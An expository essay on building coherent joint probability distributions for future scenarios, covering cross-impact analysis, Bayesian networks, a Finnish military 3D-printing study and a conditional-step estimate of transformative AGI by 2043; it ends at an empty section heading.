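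A draw can also contain a believable number of developments that make no sense together. A professional forecast of the 2020 US presidential election had this problem. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, examines 40,000 simulated elections from the forecasting site led by Nate Silver. The chances for each state looked about right individually. But in the roughly 1% of simulations where Donald Trump won New Jersey, a state he was expected to lose badly, his chance of winning Alaska was 58%, compared with 80% in the simulations where he lost New Jersey.

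This is hard to defend, because a Trump win in New Jersey would most likely come from a large polling error or a late national swing, and either should have helped him in Alaska too. The post's author had guessed that the forecasters were adding independent errors to each state. The simulations suggested that this was only part of the explanation, because many correlations between states were too low and some were negative.

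The low correlations may have distorted the forecasts for individual states too. If errors in different states are nearly independent, they mostly cancel out in the national total. To keep the national result uncertain enough, the forecasters would have had to exaggerate the uncertainty in each state, which could be why Joe Biden had a 2% chance in Alabama. A reader who raises every credence to 0.55 to get some turbulent worlds makes the same mistake.

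Silver replied that his site had based its correlations on detailed data, and that such criticisms tended to be "more debatable than wrong". One commenter on the post argued that an enormous upset in one state might well come from something peculiar to that state. This argument has some merit. A forecaster who sees an odd combination should look for an explanation, since there sometimes is one.

A future drawn from Kokotajlo's list might combine stagnating computer hardware with a hardware overhang. Kokotajlo noted that stagnation makes an overhang less likely and that rapid improvement makes it more likely. If a reader gives stagnation 0.3 and an overhang 0.4, independent draws will combine them 12% of the time, which is probably too often. The combination is still possible, because companies could pile up large numbers of mediocre chips before anyone wrote the software. The example shows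 that independent draws leave out a correlation, but it gives no reason to lower either credence.

### Contradictory pairs

Some combinations come close to being contradictions. The list in Kokotajlo's post has three pairs of entries that are near opposites:

- Computing hardware improves dramatically, or it stagnates.
- There is a hardware overhang, or an underhang, in which researchers know how to build advanced AI before the necessary hardware exists.
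- Espionage gains an advantage over counterespionage, or the reverse.

A reader might give the first entry in each of the three pairs a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.3. If the two entries in a pair can't both happen, these credences imply a 30% chance that neither does. The button draws each entry independently, so it draws both 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time. The chance that all three pairs avoid a contradiction is 0.88³, or 68%, so 32% of the futures contain at least one contradiction.

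Kokotajlo left this to the user, suggesting that they redo futures that seem silly or flip a coin between two entries that seem contradictory. Both remedies remove the contradictions but also change the probabilities. Redoing the contradictory futures discards 12 of every 100 draws. The first entry happens in 28 of the remaining 88 and the second in 18, so their probabilities fall to 28/88 = 0.32 and 18/88 = 0.20.

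| Hardware | What the reader meant | Independent draws | After discarding contradictions | After flipping a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves dramatically | 40% | 28% | 32% | 34% |
| Stagnates | 30% | 18% | 20% | 24% |
| Both | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 30% | 42% | 48% | 42% |

Stagnation is about a third less probable in the futures that remain, but the reader may not notice because the boxes still show 0.4 and 0.3. Changing how we choose between the two entries when both are drawn wouldn't fix this. Independent draws leave out both entries 42% of the time, and choosing one entry in the other cases can't reduce that to the correct 30%.

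The solution is to make one draw for the pair. A random whole number from 1 to 100 would mean dramatic improvement if it is 40 or less, stagnation if it is from 41 to 70, and neither if it is higher. This reproduces the reader's credences exactly. It also reveals incoherent credences that separate boxes hide. Someone who gives two exclusive entries 0.6 and 0.5 will run out of numbers, because those credences add up to more than 1.

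Two entries that seem incompatible might both happen at different times. Hardware might stagnate for several years and then improve quickly. Quantum computers could give spies an advantage by breaking today's encryption, until everyone switched to a kind that quantum computers can't break. If the reader gives a 5% chance to hardware both stagnating and improving, the four outcomes become 35% for improvement only, 25% for stagnation only, 5% for both and 35% for neither. The button gives no dates, so it can't show which came first. Kokotajlo's alternative method, which draws five years at a time, mostly avoids this problem.

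He also suggested choosing between contradictory entries based on the rest of the draw. This restores some of the missing correlation by hand, whereas the methods in the next section include it from the start. But the user may choose whichever entry makes the better story, which is the habit the button was meant to prevent.

Redrawing a future just because it seems silly is riskier than removing a contradiction. If a reader with 47 credences of 0.35 rejected every draw with more than 16 developments, they would throw away about half of the draws, and the rest would contain 13.9 developments on average. In effect, they would have lowered every credence from 0.35 to about 0.30 without finding anything wrong with any of them.

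### Perhaps the future really is crazy

Perhaps Kokotajlo himself tended to picture advanced AI arriving in a world like today's. If so, a good set of credences would have produced futures that felt too crazy to him. He would then have put back the bias the list was supposed to correct by lowering his credences until the futures felt normal.

Gabry and colleagues could reject their first simulations because people know roughly how polluted air can get. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the next twenty years, so a reader who calls a future crazy is making another forecast, usually a quick one. It isn't obvious why that forecast should overrule 47 separate judgments.

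Some developments since 2020 would have looked odd in a draw. A reader in June 2020 might well have wanted to redo a draw in which a mathematician proves the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI and chatbots persuade people better than champion debaters do. This is a reason not to treat surprise as proof of error, but a weak one, because those developments all come from progress in AI, and the list also includes world government and human cloning.

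The opposite bias is also possible, since anyone who spends weeks collecting dramatic possibilities may come to overestimate their likelihood. Kokotajlo's feeling that the futures were too crazy could have been a useful correction for this, but we can't tell from the feeling alone which bias is at work.

History can help if the reader describes a past period in the same terms as the list. The years from 1935 to 1950 brought a world war, nuclear weapons, the first electronic computers, the United Nations, Indian independence and a communist government in China. To someone in 1935, a random draw containing all of these would probably have looked like a mistake. But that period was unusually eventful, and choosing it for that reason would make eventful futures seem more normal than they are. It would be fairer to pick several starting years at random and count how many comparable developments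 followed each one. The periods should be about as long as the reader expects to wait for advanced AI, since 15 years leave more time for upheaval than four.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because historians already know which developments mattered. A list written in 1935 would have contained many things that never happened and missed some that did. The number of memorable events in a period is therefore not directly comparable with the sum of the credences. That number is more useful for judging whether a particular future is too eventful to believe.

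Another safeguard is to ask readers who find the futures too crazy which credences they would lower and why. A reader might have given a world government 10% because it was hard to imagine what would rule it out, and if 1% seems closer on reflection, lowering it is a good correction. Cutting every credence by a third because the results feel strange is much harder to justify, since it treats the best-supported entries and the wildest guesses alike.

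### Checking a set of credences

A reader can combine these tests in half an hour or so, with a spreadsheet in place of the button.

1. Before drawing anything, write down how many entries should happen on average, over quiet and turbulent worlds together. Count entries, not events, because one event can tick several boxes.
2. Add up the credences. If the sum is much higher or lower than the number from the first step, look for particular entries to change, and consider whether the first number was wrong.
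3. Replace each pair of near opposites with a single draw, including an outcome for "neither" and, if the two could happen in turn, one for "both".
4. Decide whether the world might be generally calm or generally turbulent. If so, give each kind of world a probability and its own credences, and check that their weighted average matches the original credence for every entry. Then draw the kind of world first and the entries second.
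5. Draw about 20 futures with a real random number generator, and keep all of them, however silly they look.
6. Next to each future that seems wrong, write down why. Too many developments on average is a reason to lower credences, while a contradiction or an odd combination is a reason to change how the entries are drawn together. If the only complaint is that the future feels unfamiliar, leave the credences alone until a better reason turns up.

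## From the Future card game to computed scenario probabilities

In the 1960s card game Future, one event could change the chances of another. Kokotajlo's button lacks this feature, so a war never makes a chip collapse more likely. The forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed the game for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company, which gave away many thousands of copies as a promotion.

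Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, explains that each card in Future described one future event and gave its probability, which was mostly his and Helmer's judgment. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it affected the events on other cards. For example, the event might raise the probability of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%, and the card gave a brief reason for each change. By the end, the players had one stack of events that had happened and another of events that hadn't.

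Gordon writes that an event happened if the die showed at least the event's probability, which seems to be the wrong way round. If the faces run from 5% to 100% in steps of five, an event with a probability of 80% should happen on the 16 faces that show 80% or less. Under the printed rule, it would happen on only five faces, and unlikely events would happen more often than likely ones.

Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely. Sometimes the best choice was to invest in a different event whose card would then help the one they wanted.

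The card backs only took effect when an event happened, which can distort the probabilities. In the earlier example, a war has a 20% chance, a chip collapse has a 25% chance, and a war raises the chance of a collapse to 60%. If players decide the war first and leave the collapse at 25% whenever there is no war, the overall chance of a collapse becomes:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 32%

The overall chance of a collapse stays at 25% only if the absence of a war lowers it to about 16%. When Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program in 1968, they kept the rule that an event has no effect if it doesn't happen. They recognized that this was too simple, and later versions of the method corrected it.

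### How a cross-impact study works

The game grew into the cross-impact method, which forecasters have since applied to subjects such as air traffic in Paris and the Canadian lumber industry. Researchers first search the literature and interview experts to choose a set of events, usually between 10 and 40, and anything they leave out can't influence the results.

Experts then give each event an initial probability. In some studies, they judge each event as if none of the others had happened. In others, they allow for everything else that might happen, so the initial probabilities are marginal. Researchers have to make clear in the questionnaire which kind they want, because an expert could consistently give a chip collapse a 16% chance without a war and a 25% chance overall.

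Next, the experts take each event in turn and judge how likely each of the others would be if it happened. This takes n² − n conditional probabilities for n events, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for 40. Gordon warns that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high". The 2,162 judgments for Kokotajlo's list would take about 36 hours at one a minute.

A computer program then has to apply these judgments in a simulation. Gordon and Hayward's first formula was:

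new P = P + a × P × (1 − P)

Here *a* runs from −1 for the strongest harmful effect to +1 for the strongest helpful one. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it allows little change in low probabilities. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) reports the researcher Selwyn Enzer's objection that even the strongest effect could only raise a 20% chance to 36%.

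Enzer used odds instead, and Gordon's later version of the method does the same. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = P / (1 − P)

In a sample matrix from Gordon, event 1 has a probability of 25%, or odds of 0.33. If event 2 happens, the probability of event 1 rises to 60%, or odds of 1.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.33 = 4.5, so the program multiplies the odds of event 1 by 4.5 whenever event 2 happens. Multiplying the probability itself could give impossible results. The rise from 25% to 60% is a factor of 2.4, and if something else had already raised event 1 to 50%, multiplying by 2.4 would take it to 120%. Multiplying the odds by 4.5 takes it from 50% to 82%.

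The program also needs a ratio for the case in which event 2 doesn't happen. It can calculate this from the rule that a marginal probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones. Event 2 has a probability of 40%, so:

P(event 1 | no event 2) = (0.25 − 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.60 = 1.7%

Anyone who gives event 1 a 60% probability if event 2 has happened has therefore accepted, perhaps without noticing, that event 1 almost never happens without event 2. Showing experts the implied probability of event 1 without event 2 would be an easy way to check whether they meant the 60%.

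One run of the simulation goes as follows:

1. Pick an undecided event at random.
2. Decide at random whether it happens, using its current probability.
3. Adjust the odds of the other events, using one set of ratios if the event happened and another if it didn't.
4. Continue until every event has been decided.

Each run produces one scenario, and an event's new probability is the share of many runs in which it happens. If the experts judged each event in isolation, the new probabilities add the effects of interactions between events. If they gave marginal probabilities, the results should be close to their original estimates, and a large difference suggests that some of their judgments conflict.

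Gordon and Hayward used 1,000 runs. Schindler cites a later finding that the results are stable after about 50, which seems too few. For an event with a probability of 20%, the typical random error is nearly 6 percentage points after 50 runs and a little over 1 point after 1,000. Estimating the probability of an individual scenario takes far more runs, since a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would probably not appear in 1,000 runs.

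The method's other main weakness, which more runs can't fix, is that experts only judge events in pairs. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and either of two other events would raise it to 50%. If both happen, a program that multiplies the odds by both ratios gives 90%. *Markov Formulation of Cross-Impact Analysis for Impact Assessment and Forecasting* (Swain, Halverson and colleagues, 1991) describes another common shortcut, averaging the conditional probabilities, which gives 50%. Multiplying makes sense if the two events are separate causes, and averaging makes sense if they are two signs of the same thing, but the experts' answers don't show which is the case.

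### Limits on a conditional probability

If the initial probabilities are marginal, they restrict the estimates the experts can give next. In Gordon's example, event n has a probability of 0.50 and event m has a probability of 0.60. Out of 100 possible futures, n happens in 50 and m in 60. Those counts add up to 110, so both events must happen in at least 10 futures. They can happen together in at most 50, because n happens in only 50.

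To get the probability of n given m, keep only the 60 futures with m. Between 10 and 50 of them also contain n, so the probability must be between 10/60 and 50/60, or from 0.17 to 0.83. An expert who says that n never happens after m has contradicted one of their earlier answers. In general:

(P(n) + P(m) − 1) / P(m) ≤ P(n | m) ≤ P(n) / P(m)

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0, and if the right side is above 1, the upper limit is 1. Gordon's derivation of the lower limit has the inequality sign reversed, which would make it a second upper limit. The sign is correct in his combined formula, in his numerical example, and in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis* (Panula-Ontto, 2016).

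Gordon thinks one of the method's main benefits is that experts learn something when they discover such a conflict and have to decide which answer to change. But the limits rarely catch mistakes about unlikely events. If a war has a 20% chance and a chip collapse has a 25% chance, the probability of a collapse given a war can be anything from 0 to 100%, and the probability of a war given a collapse can be anything up to 80%. Most entries on a list like Kokotajlo's would probably get credences below 50%, so nearly every answer would fall within the limits.

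### Checking pairs with Bayes' rule

A stricter test uses the fact that there are two ways to calculate the probability that both events happen. This is Bayes' rule:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Gordon's sample matrix has four events, with initial probabilities of 25%, 40%, 75% and 50%. All twelve conditional probabilities are within the limits, but those for each of the six pairs of events violate Bayes' rule.

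| Pair | Probability of both, from the first event | Probability of both, from the second event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1250 | 0.2400 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2125 | 0.1125 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1000 | 0.1250 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2400 | 0.3750 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.2200 | 0.3500 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4500 | 0.2750 |

For events 1 and 3, even the directions of the effects conflict. If event 1 happens, the probability of event 3 rises from 75% to 85%, but if event 3 happens, the probability of event 1 falls from 25% to 15%. Ordinary conditional probabilities can't behave this way, because if learning that one event happened makes the other more likely, the reverse must also be true.

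A simulation that decides events in random order hides the conflict. If only these two events are considered, both happen in about 21% of runs when the program decides event 1 first, and in about 11% when it decides event 3 first. Over many runs, both happen about 16% of the time, which neither answer implies.

Researchers could also use Bayes' rule to ask fewer questions. As Swain and colleagues note, half of the conditional probabilities can be calculated from the other half, which would reduce the 2,162 questions about Kokotajlo's list to 1,081. But if an expert answers only one question about each pair, researchers can't check whether the expert's answer to the other would conflict with it.

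A set of probabilities can satisfy Bayes' rule for every pair of developments and still be incoherent. Suppose an expert gives each of three developments a 50% chance and says that no two of them can happen together. Each pair is consistent, but the three probabilities add up to 150%, and the total for developments that exclude one another can't exceed 100%.

### Causes and evidence

Gordon's matrix makes more sense if its entries describe causes. An AI accident might make strict regulation more likely, while strict regulation makes an accident less likely. These effects are consistent because which one applies depends on whether the accident or the regulation comes first.

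The entries in *A Cross-Impact Gaming Approach to Global Modeling* (Helmer, 1977) are explicitly causal effects, not correlations. Helmer proposed dividing a simulation of the next 50 years into ten five-year "scenes". An event in one scene could affect other events only from the next scene onwards, so accidents and regulation can affect each other in opposite directions without contradiction.

People who fill in the matrix may not know which kind of answer researchers want. Schindler cites a finding by Mitchell and Tydeman, two other developers of the method, that participants were often confused by the questions and frequently took "if A occurs, how likely is B?" to mean "if A occurs first, how likely is B to follow?" Bayes' rule doesn't apply to answers to the second question, so answers that break the rule may show only that the question was unclear.

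Another of Gordon's examples, about five events in the chemical industry, shows that the difference affects the results. To test the effect of more government intervention in innovation, he set its probability to 100% and reran the simulation.

| Event | Initial probability | Judgment if intervention happens | Simulation with intervention certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics grows sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
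| Computers do much chemical research | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Conventional research pays off less | 20% | 40% | 29% |

Every simulated figure is about halfway between the initial probability and the judgment because the program decides events in random order. In half of the runs, it decides the other event before it reaches the intervention, so the intervention has no effect.

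If the judgments are conditional probabilities, these results are wrong. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that research will pay off less if the government intervenes, and then learns that the government will intervene, should believe 40%, not 29%. If the judgments are causal, the halving is reasonable only if the intervention is equally likely to come before or after each of the other events. A forecaster who knows something about the likely order should use that knowledge instead of assuming a random order.

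A purely causal matrix, however, misses correlations that come from a shared cause. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, give the example of a building with a smoke alarm and a heat alarm. Neither sets off the other, but both tend to go off in a fire. A matrix of only their direct effects on each other would treat them as independent. Similarly, a purely causal matrix of developments before advanced AI would miss the correlations that come from not knowing when advanced AI will arrive.

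Conditional probabilities include such correlations, but they can mislead people who want to test a policy. A heat alarm is more likely to go off if the smoke alarm has gone off by itself, but not if someone has pressed the smoke alarm's test button. Raising an event's probability to 100% to represent a policy is like pressing the test button, so it requires causal judgments. A forecaster still needs conditional probabilities to estimate how likely a scenario is.

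Putting the events in time order would help with both, but it takes much more work. Swain and colleagues show how to model the chance of moving from each combination of events to any other in the next time step. Their example uses forecasts from the 1980s about AI systems with common sense, systems that reason by analogy, and systems that plan against an adversary. With six events, a full model needs up to 2,080 probabilities even if no event can be undone, compared with 60 for the ordinary method. They suggest approximating most of these from pairs of events, which brings back the earlier problem of how to combine several effects.

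### Finding a joint distribution

Researchers soon looked for ways to get scenarios without relying on random runs. In the early 1970s, Norman Dalkey worked out how to find a possible set of scenario probabilities for a matrix that already obeys the laws of probability. This was an improvement, but Gordon's own example suggests that few matrices would meet that condition.

In 1972, Murray Turoff instead trusted people to give consistent answers if a computer showed them the consequences and let them revise. His program started with the event whose probability was closest to 0 or 1, and assumed that it wouldn't happen if the probability was near 0, or that it would if the probability was near 1. It then adjusted the probabilities of the remaining events and repeated the process until every event was decided. This produced a single scenario, and Schindler saw little reason to think that it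 was the only one that mattered.

Some methods avoid the problem by not using probabilities. Researchers have used one of these, cross-impact balances, to build five AI scenarios. Other methods correct inconsistent answers. The French method SMIC, from 1974, adjusted experts' answers as little as possible to make them obey the laws of probability. Panula-Ontto notes that SMIC had many possible solutions, so the choice among them was partly arbitrary.

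Roponen and Salo, of Aalto University in Finland, developed a newer way to repair the answers. They ask experts how many times more likely one outcome becomes if another is known to occur. This number is a cross-impact multiplier:

C = P(A | B) / P(A) = P(both) / (P(A) × P(B))

A multiplier of 1 means that the two developments are independent. For the war and the chip collapse, it is 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and calculating it in the other direction gives the same result, 0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4. Experts therefore need to give only one answer for each pair, and they can't say that A makes B more likely while B makes A less likely. The method treats the multipliers as conditional information, so they cover shared causes as well as direct effects.

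Roponen and Salo's method also allows more than two outcomes. They illustrate it with Soisalo, a fictional island that wants carbon-free electricity by 2060. Nuclear power has three possible levels of production, renewables have four, and energy storage has three possible capacities, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 scenarios.

An imaginary observer provides the probabilities and multipliers, which all look reasonable. But when Roponen and Salo use them to calculate the probabilities of the twelve combinations of nuclear power and renewables, the results add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Even this small excess means that no joint distribution can match all of the observer's numbers.

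The method therefore looks for the joint distribution that comes closest. For each pair of outcomes, it compares the probability that both happen under the experts' answers with the probability under the candidate distribution. It squares the differences and makes their sum as small as possible:

minimise the sum of (fitted P(both) − C × P(A) × P(B))²

The final probabilities must add up to 1, none can be negative, and every marginal probability must match what the experts gave.

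In the example with three developments, the expert gave each one a 50% chance and each pair a 0% chance. These probabilities cannot all hold. The closest joint distribution gives a probability of 1/6 to each development happening alone and to each pair happening together. Each development then has a probability of 3/6, as the expert said. There is no chance that all three happen or that none does.

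This is a sensible compromise if the expert is confident about the 50% figures, but a bad one if the developments really do exclude one another, because half of the probability now goes to scenarios that can't happen. The calculation keeps the marginal probabilities and adjusts the interactions, regardless of which answers were wrong, so an expert who is surer about the interactions needs to lower the marginal probabilities first. Roponen and Salo's method can also be used to identify the answers that differ most from the fitted result, so that the experts can start their revisions there.

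Even consistent answers leave many joint distributions possible, because there are far more scenarios than pairs of outcomes. With 11 factors that have three outcomes each, experts can give at most 495 multipliers, but there are 177,147 scenarios. Among the distributions that fit the answers, Roponen and Salo's calculation tends towards one that spreads probability fairly evenly.

They tested how much this matters by generating ten random joint distributions, each with 6,561 scenarios. They calculated the correct marginal probabilities and multipliers from each one and gave only those to the method. The method reproduced these inputs exactly but didn't recover the original scenario probabilities, because the inputs don't capture interactions among three or more factors. They chose random distributions as a worst case, and real developments probably have simpler relationships. Still, a forecaster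 shouldn't put much weight on the exact probability of any one scenario. The probability of a broad group of scenarios, such as all those with both a war and a chip collapse, depends much more directly on the experts' estimates.

### Bayesian networks and fewer questions

Many pairs of developments are nearly unrelated once a forecaster knows about a third. In Soisalo, a lot of nuclear power makes large investments in renewables less likely, and a lot of wind and solar power creates a need for storage. The level of nuclear power therefore helps a forecaster predict storage, but only through its link to renewables. A forecaster who already knows the level of renewables learns nothing more about storage from the level of nuclear power. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

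In a Bayesian network, each factor is a point in a diagram, and arrows connect the factors that are directly relevant to each other. The network for Soisalo has an arrow from nuclear power to renewables and another from renewables to storage. Each factor also has a table of probabilities for every combination of the factors with arrows leading to it. The probability of a scenario is then a simple product:

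P(nuclear, renewables, storage) = P(nuclear) × P(renewables | nuclear) × P(storage | renewables)

Because no arrow connects nuclear power and storage, the observer needs 24 multipliers instead of 33. The reduction is much larger for a long list. If a forecaster arranges Kokotajlo's 47 entries so that each depends directly on no more than three earlier ones, at most 135 pairs need a multiplier, compared with 1,081 without the network. The tables contain at most 359 probabilities, which are enough to calculate the probability of any of the 141 trillion scenarios.

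Computers can also process large networks quickly. Roponen and Salo built a test network of 121 factors with three outcomes each, which have about 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations. An ordinary laptop calculated the network's tables in 0.36 seconds. When they tried to fit all the scenario probabilities at once without a network, computers ran out of memory at tens of thousands of scenarios.

A network is also a convenient way to represent a shared cause. In the earlier example of calm and turbulent worlds, the forecaster could draw one arrow from the type of world to each of the 47 entries. This takes one probability for the type of world and two for each entry, or 95 numbers, which produce a correlation in all 1,081 pairs of entries. Asking about the pairs separately would take far longer, and the answers would probably conflict. The date when advanced AI arrives could be represented as a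 shared cause in the same way, with outcomes such as "before 2030", "2030 to 2040" and "later".

But every missing arrow is also an assumption. Someone who leaves out the arrow between a war and a chip collapse assumes that, once the factors leading to the collapse are known, knowing whether the war happened would not change the collapse's probability. A forecaster can easily leave out an arrow just because nobody thought of the connection. The forecaster would also need to merge overlapping entries before drawing anything.

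### Three-dimensional printing in the Finnish military

Roponen and Salo used their method to study how 3D printing might affect the Finnish Defence Forces by 2035. The military was interested in printing spare parts, especially during a crisis. The researchers chose ten factors with three outcomes each, based on a literature review and interviews. A small panel of specialists in military logistics and 3D printing then discussed them in a four-hour video workshop. The panel split one factor, progress in printing, into speed and cost, which made 11 factors and 177,147 scenarios.

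The experts agreed on a probability for each outcome. They then rated how one outcome would affect another on a scale from −3 to 3, and skipped pairs that they thought added no new information. The researchers converted the ratings to multipliers of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. This method made the questions quick to answer, but the ratings still conflicted in many places.

One conflict concerned the cost of printing. The experts judged that stable growth in the global industry would raise the probability of some possible costs and lower none. This is impossible because exactly one of the costs must occur, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. The three costs had probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. If stable growth multiplied only the 40% by 1.5, for example, the total would be 50% + 60% + 10% = 120%.

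The experts gave printed spare parts a 70% chance of having little importance in peacetime and a 45% chance of having little importance in a crisis. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 31.5%. Roponen and Salo fitted a joint distribution and found a 41% chance of both, which leaves a 59% chance that printed parts matter in at least one of the two situations.

The effect is larger for combinations of several factors. Seven of the 11 factors describe the industry and conditions in Finland outside the military. Their most likely combination, in which all seven have their middle outcome, has a probability of 8.62%. Multiplying the experts' marginal probabilities gives about 1.2%. Roponen and Salo also considered a pessimistic combination, in which growth and technical progress are weak and few graduates have 3D-printing skills. Its probability is 2.28%, but multiplication gives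 only about 0.11%. Assuming independence would therefore have made this scenario look about 20 times less likely than the experts' other answers implied.

In the scenarios with the most likely outside conditions, printed parts are very likely to matter in a crisis but unlikely to matter much in peacetime. Since the military has to prepare for a crisis during peacetime, Roponen and Salo recommended paying special attention to training and procedures. Collecting digital files for printable parts takes a long time, so they also advised the military to start as soon as possible if it wanted to use them.

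Roponen and Salo also report that printed spare parts have practically no chance of becoming significant if the military uses only individual printed items or has very little access to the digital files. This sounds plausible but is hard to explain, because even the strongest negative rating only cuts a probability to a third. That would reduce the chance that printed parts matter in a crisis from 55% to about 18%, so the near-zero result must come from several ratings combined or from the fitting. The researchers could have checked it by asking the experts directly.

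The scale has a similar problem with unlikely developments. The experts gave printed parts a 1% chance of being crucial in peacetime, and the strongest positive rating could raise this only to 3%. A forecaster whose list includes world government and nuclear war would need a scale with much larger multipliers.

Nobody can check the forecasts against events until 2035, and even then one outcome will be weak evidence of whether 8.62% was a good estimate. The study shows that a small group can, with some preparation, produce a complete joint distribution in an afternoon. It is less clear that the distribution is more accurate than a simpler forecast. Gordon wrote in 1994 that nobody had proved that people judge conditional probabilities better than marginal ones, and the Finnish study didn't test this.

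## Ten conditional steps to transformative AGI by 2043

A forecaster who only wants to know how likely ten developments are to all happen needs just ten numbers and can skip most of the work of building a joint distribution.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this shortcut in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), their entry in an essay contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is roughly advanced AI with a price limit. They listed ten requirements, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities.

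| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Futures left out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60,000 |
| 2. AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24,000 |
| 3. Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3,840 |
| 4. Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2,304 |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1,060 |
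| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 742 |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 668 |
| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 467 |
| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 421 |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 400 |

All ten steps happen in only 400 of the 100,000 futures, or 0.4%. The short deadline explains much of why the probability is so low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders later guessed 3% by 2053.

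The second step is there because certain skills require slow feedback from the real world. An AGI invented in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job, and Sanders struggled to imagine one becoming the world's best swimming instructor through huge numbers of parallel trials on children. On the fourth step, he pointed out that remote-controlled robots are rare, even though plenty of intelligent people would operate them for very little pay. This suggests that robot bodies are a limitation as well as robot minds. The seventh step covers the possibility that an early, expensive superintelligence warns people to slow down.

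A war or depression counts as a derailment only if it delays transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a severe war a 40% chance and a war that derails progress a 30% chance. They gave a depression about a 10% chance, and assumed that roughly half of depressions would cause a long enough delay.

### Why the numbers can be multiplied

The rule for combining conditional probabilities is called the chain rule. For three developments it is:

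P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

We can multiply the probabilities because of how conditional probability is defined. P(B | A) is the share of futures with A that also have B, so multiplying it by P(A) gives the share of all futures that have both. Multiplying that by P(C | A and B) gives the share that have all three. The last column of the table shows the same calculation using counts.

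The chain rule doesn't assume independence. In the earlier example, multiplying the 20% chance of a war by the 60% chance of a chip collapse given a war yields the correct 12% chance of both. So if each of the ten numbers is conditional on all the earlier steps, their product is correct however strongly the steps depend on one another.

The last five steps need a slightly different reading. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sanders discussed the paper with readers, objected that if the first five steps happened by 2043, they would probably happen only just before it, which would leave very little time for a derailment afterwards. Sanders replied that transformative AGI would already exist by then, and that the derailments are events that come before it. The first five steps give the chance of getting there if nothing derails progress, and the last five give the chance that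 nothing does:

P(arrives) = P(would arrive if undisturbed) × P(no derailment | would arrive if undisturbed)

This product is valid too, as long as a disturbance can only make transformative AGI by 2043 less likely. It leaves out futures in which something unexpected brings transformative AGI sooner.

### Where the 16% for cheap inference comes from

Inference means running a trained AI system. Its cost depends on how much computation the system needs and the price of computation, and both are very uncertain over 20 years.

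For the first, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with the human brain. They estimated that reproducing the useful work done as a signal crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, takes around a million arithmetic operations. A brain with 100 trillion synapses, each carrying about one signal a second, would then do the equivalent of 10²⁰ operations per second. They used 10²⁰ to 10²¹ as their reference point, but allowed for anything from about 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ because they didn't think an AGI would have to imitate a brain.

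Suppose, in round numbers, that a chip from 2023 does 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain that does 10²¹ operations per second would take a million chips and cost $2.5 million an hour, 100,000 times the limit of $25. If chips become 100 times more cost-effective, reaching that limit would still require software that uses a thousandth of the brain's computation.

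Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave probabilities to many combinations of computing needs and prices, then added up the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25. The total was 15.6%, which they rounded to 16%. The simplified version below uses invented probabilities to show how such a sum works. It assumes a 20% chance that hardware becomes 10 times more cost-effective, a 60% chance that it becomes 100 times more cost-effective, and a 20% chance that it becomes 1,000 times more cost-effective.

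| Computation needed, relative to the brain | Probability | Chance that hardware is cheap enough | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 or less | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 1/10 | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| The same or more | 59% | 0% | 0% |

If the brain estimate is ten times too high, each percentage in the third column moves down a row, and the total rises from 16% to 27%. Sanders described a similar effect in the real calculation, saying that cutting the brain estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate somewhat.

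One critic thought the estimate was far too high, judging by existing AI. Self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴ operations per second. If driving takes 1% of a human brain, the reference point implies that it needs 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹, at least 10,000 times as many. Sanders replied that an equally wide range for driving would have run from 10¹⁴ to 10²³, which just includes the figure for the cars. He added that the cars still couldn't generalize to new places and strange situations as people do.

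The critic has the stronger argument. When a result falls at the edge of a range covering nine powers of ten, the centre of the range is probably wrong. The cars generalize poorly, which weakens the comparison, but it's hard to see why that would explain most of a 10,000-fold gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

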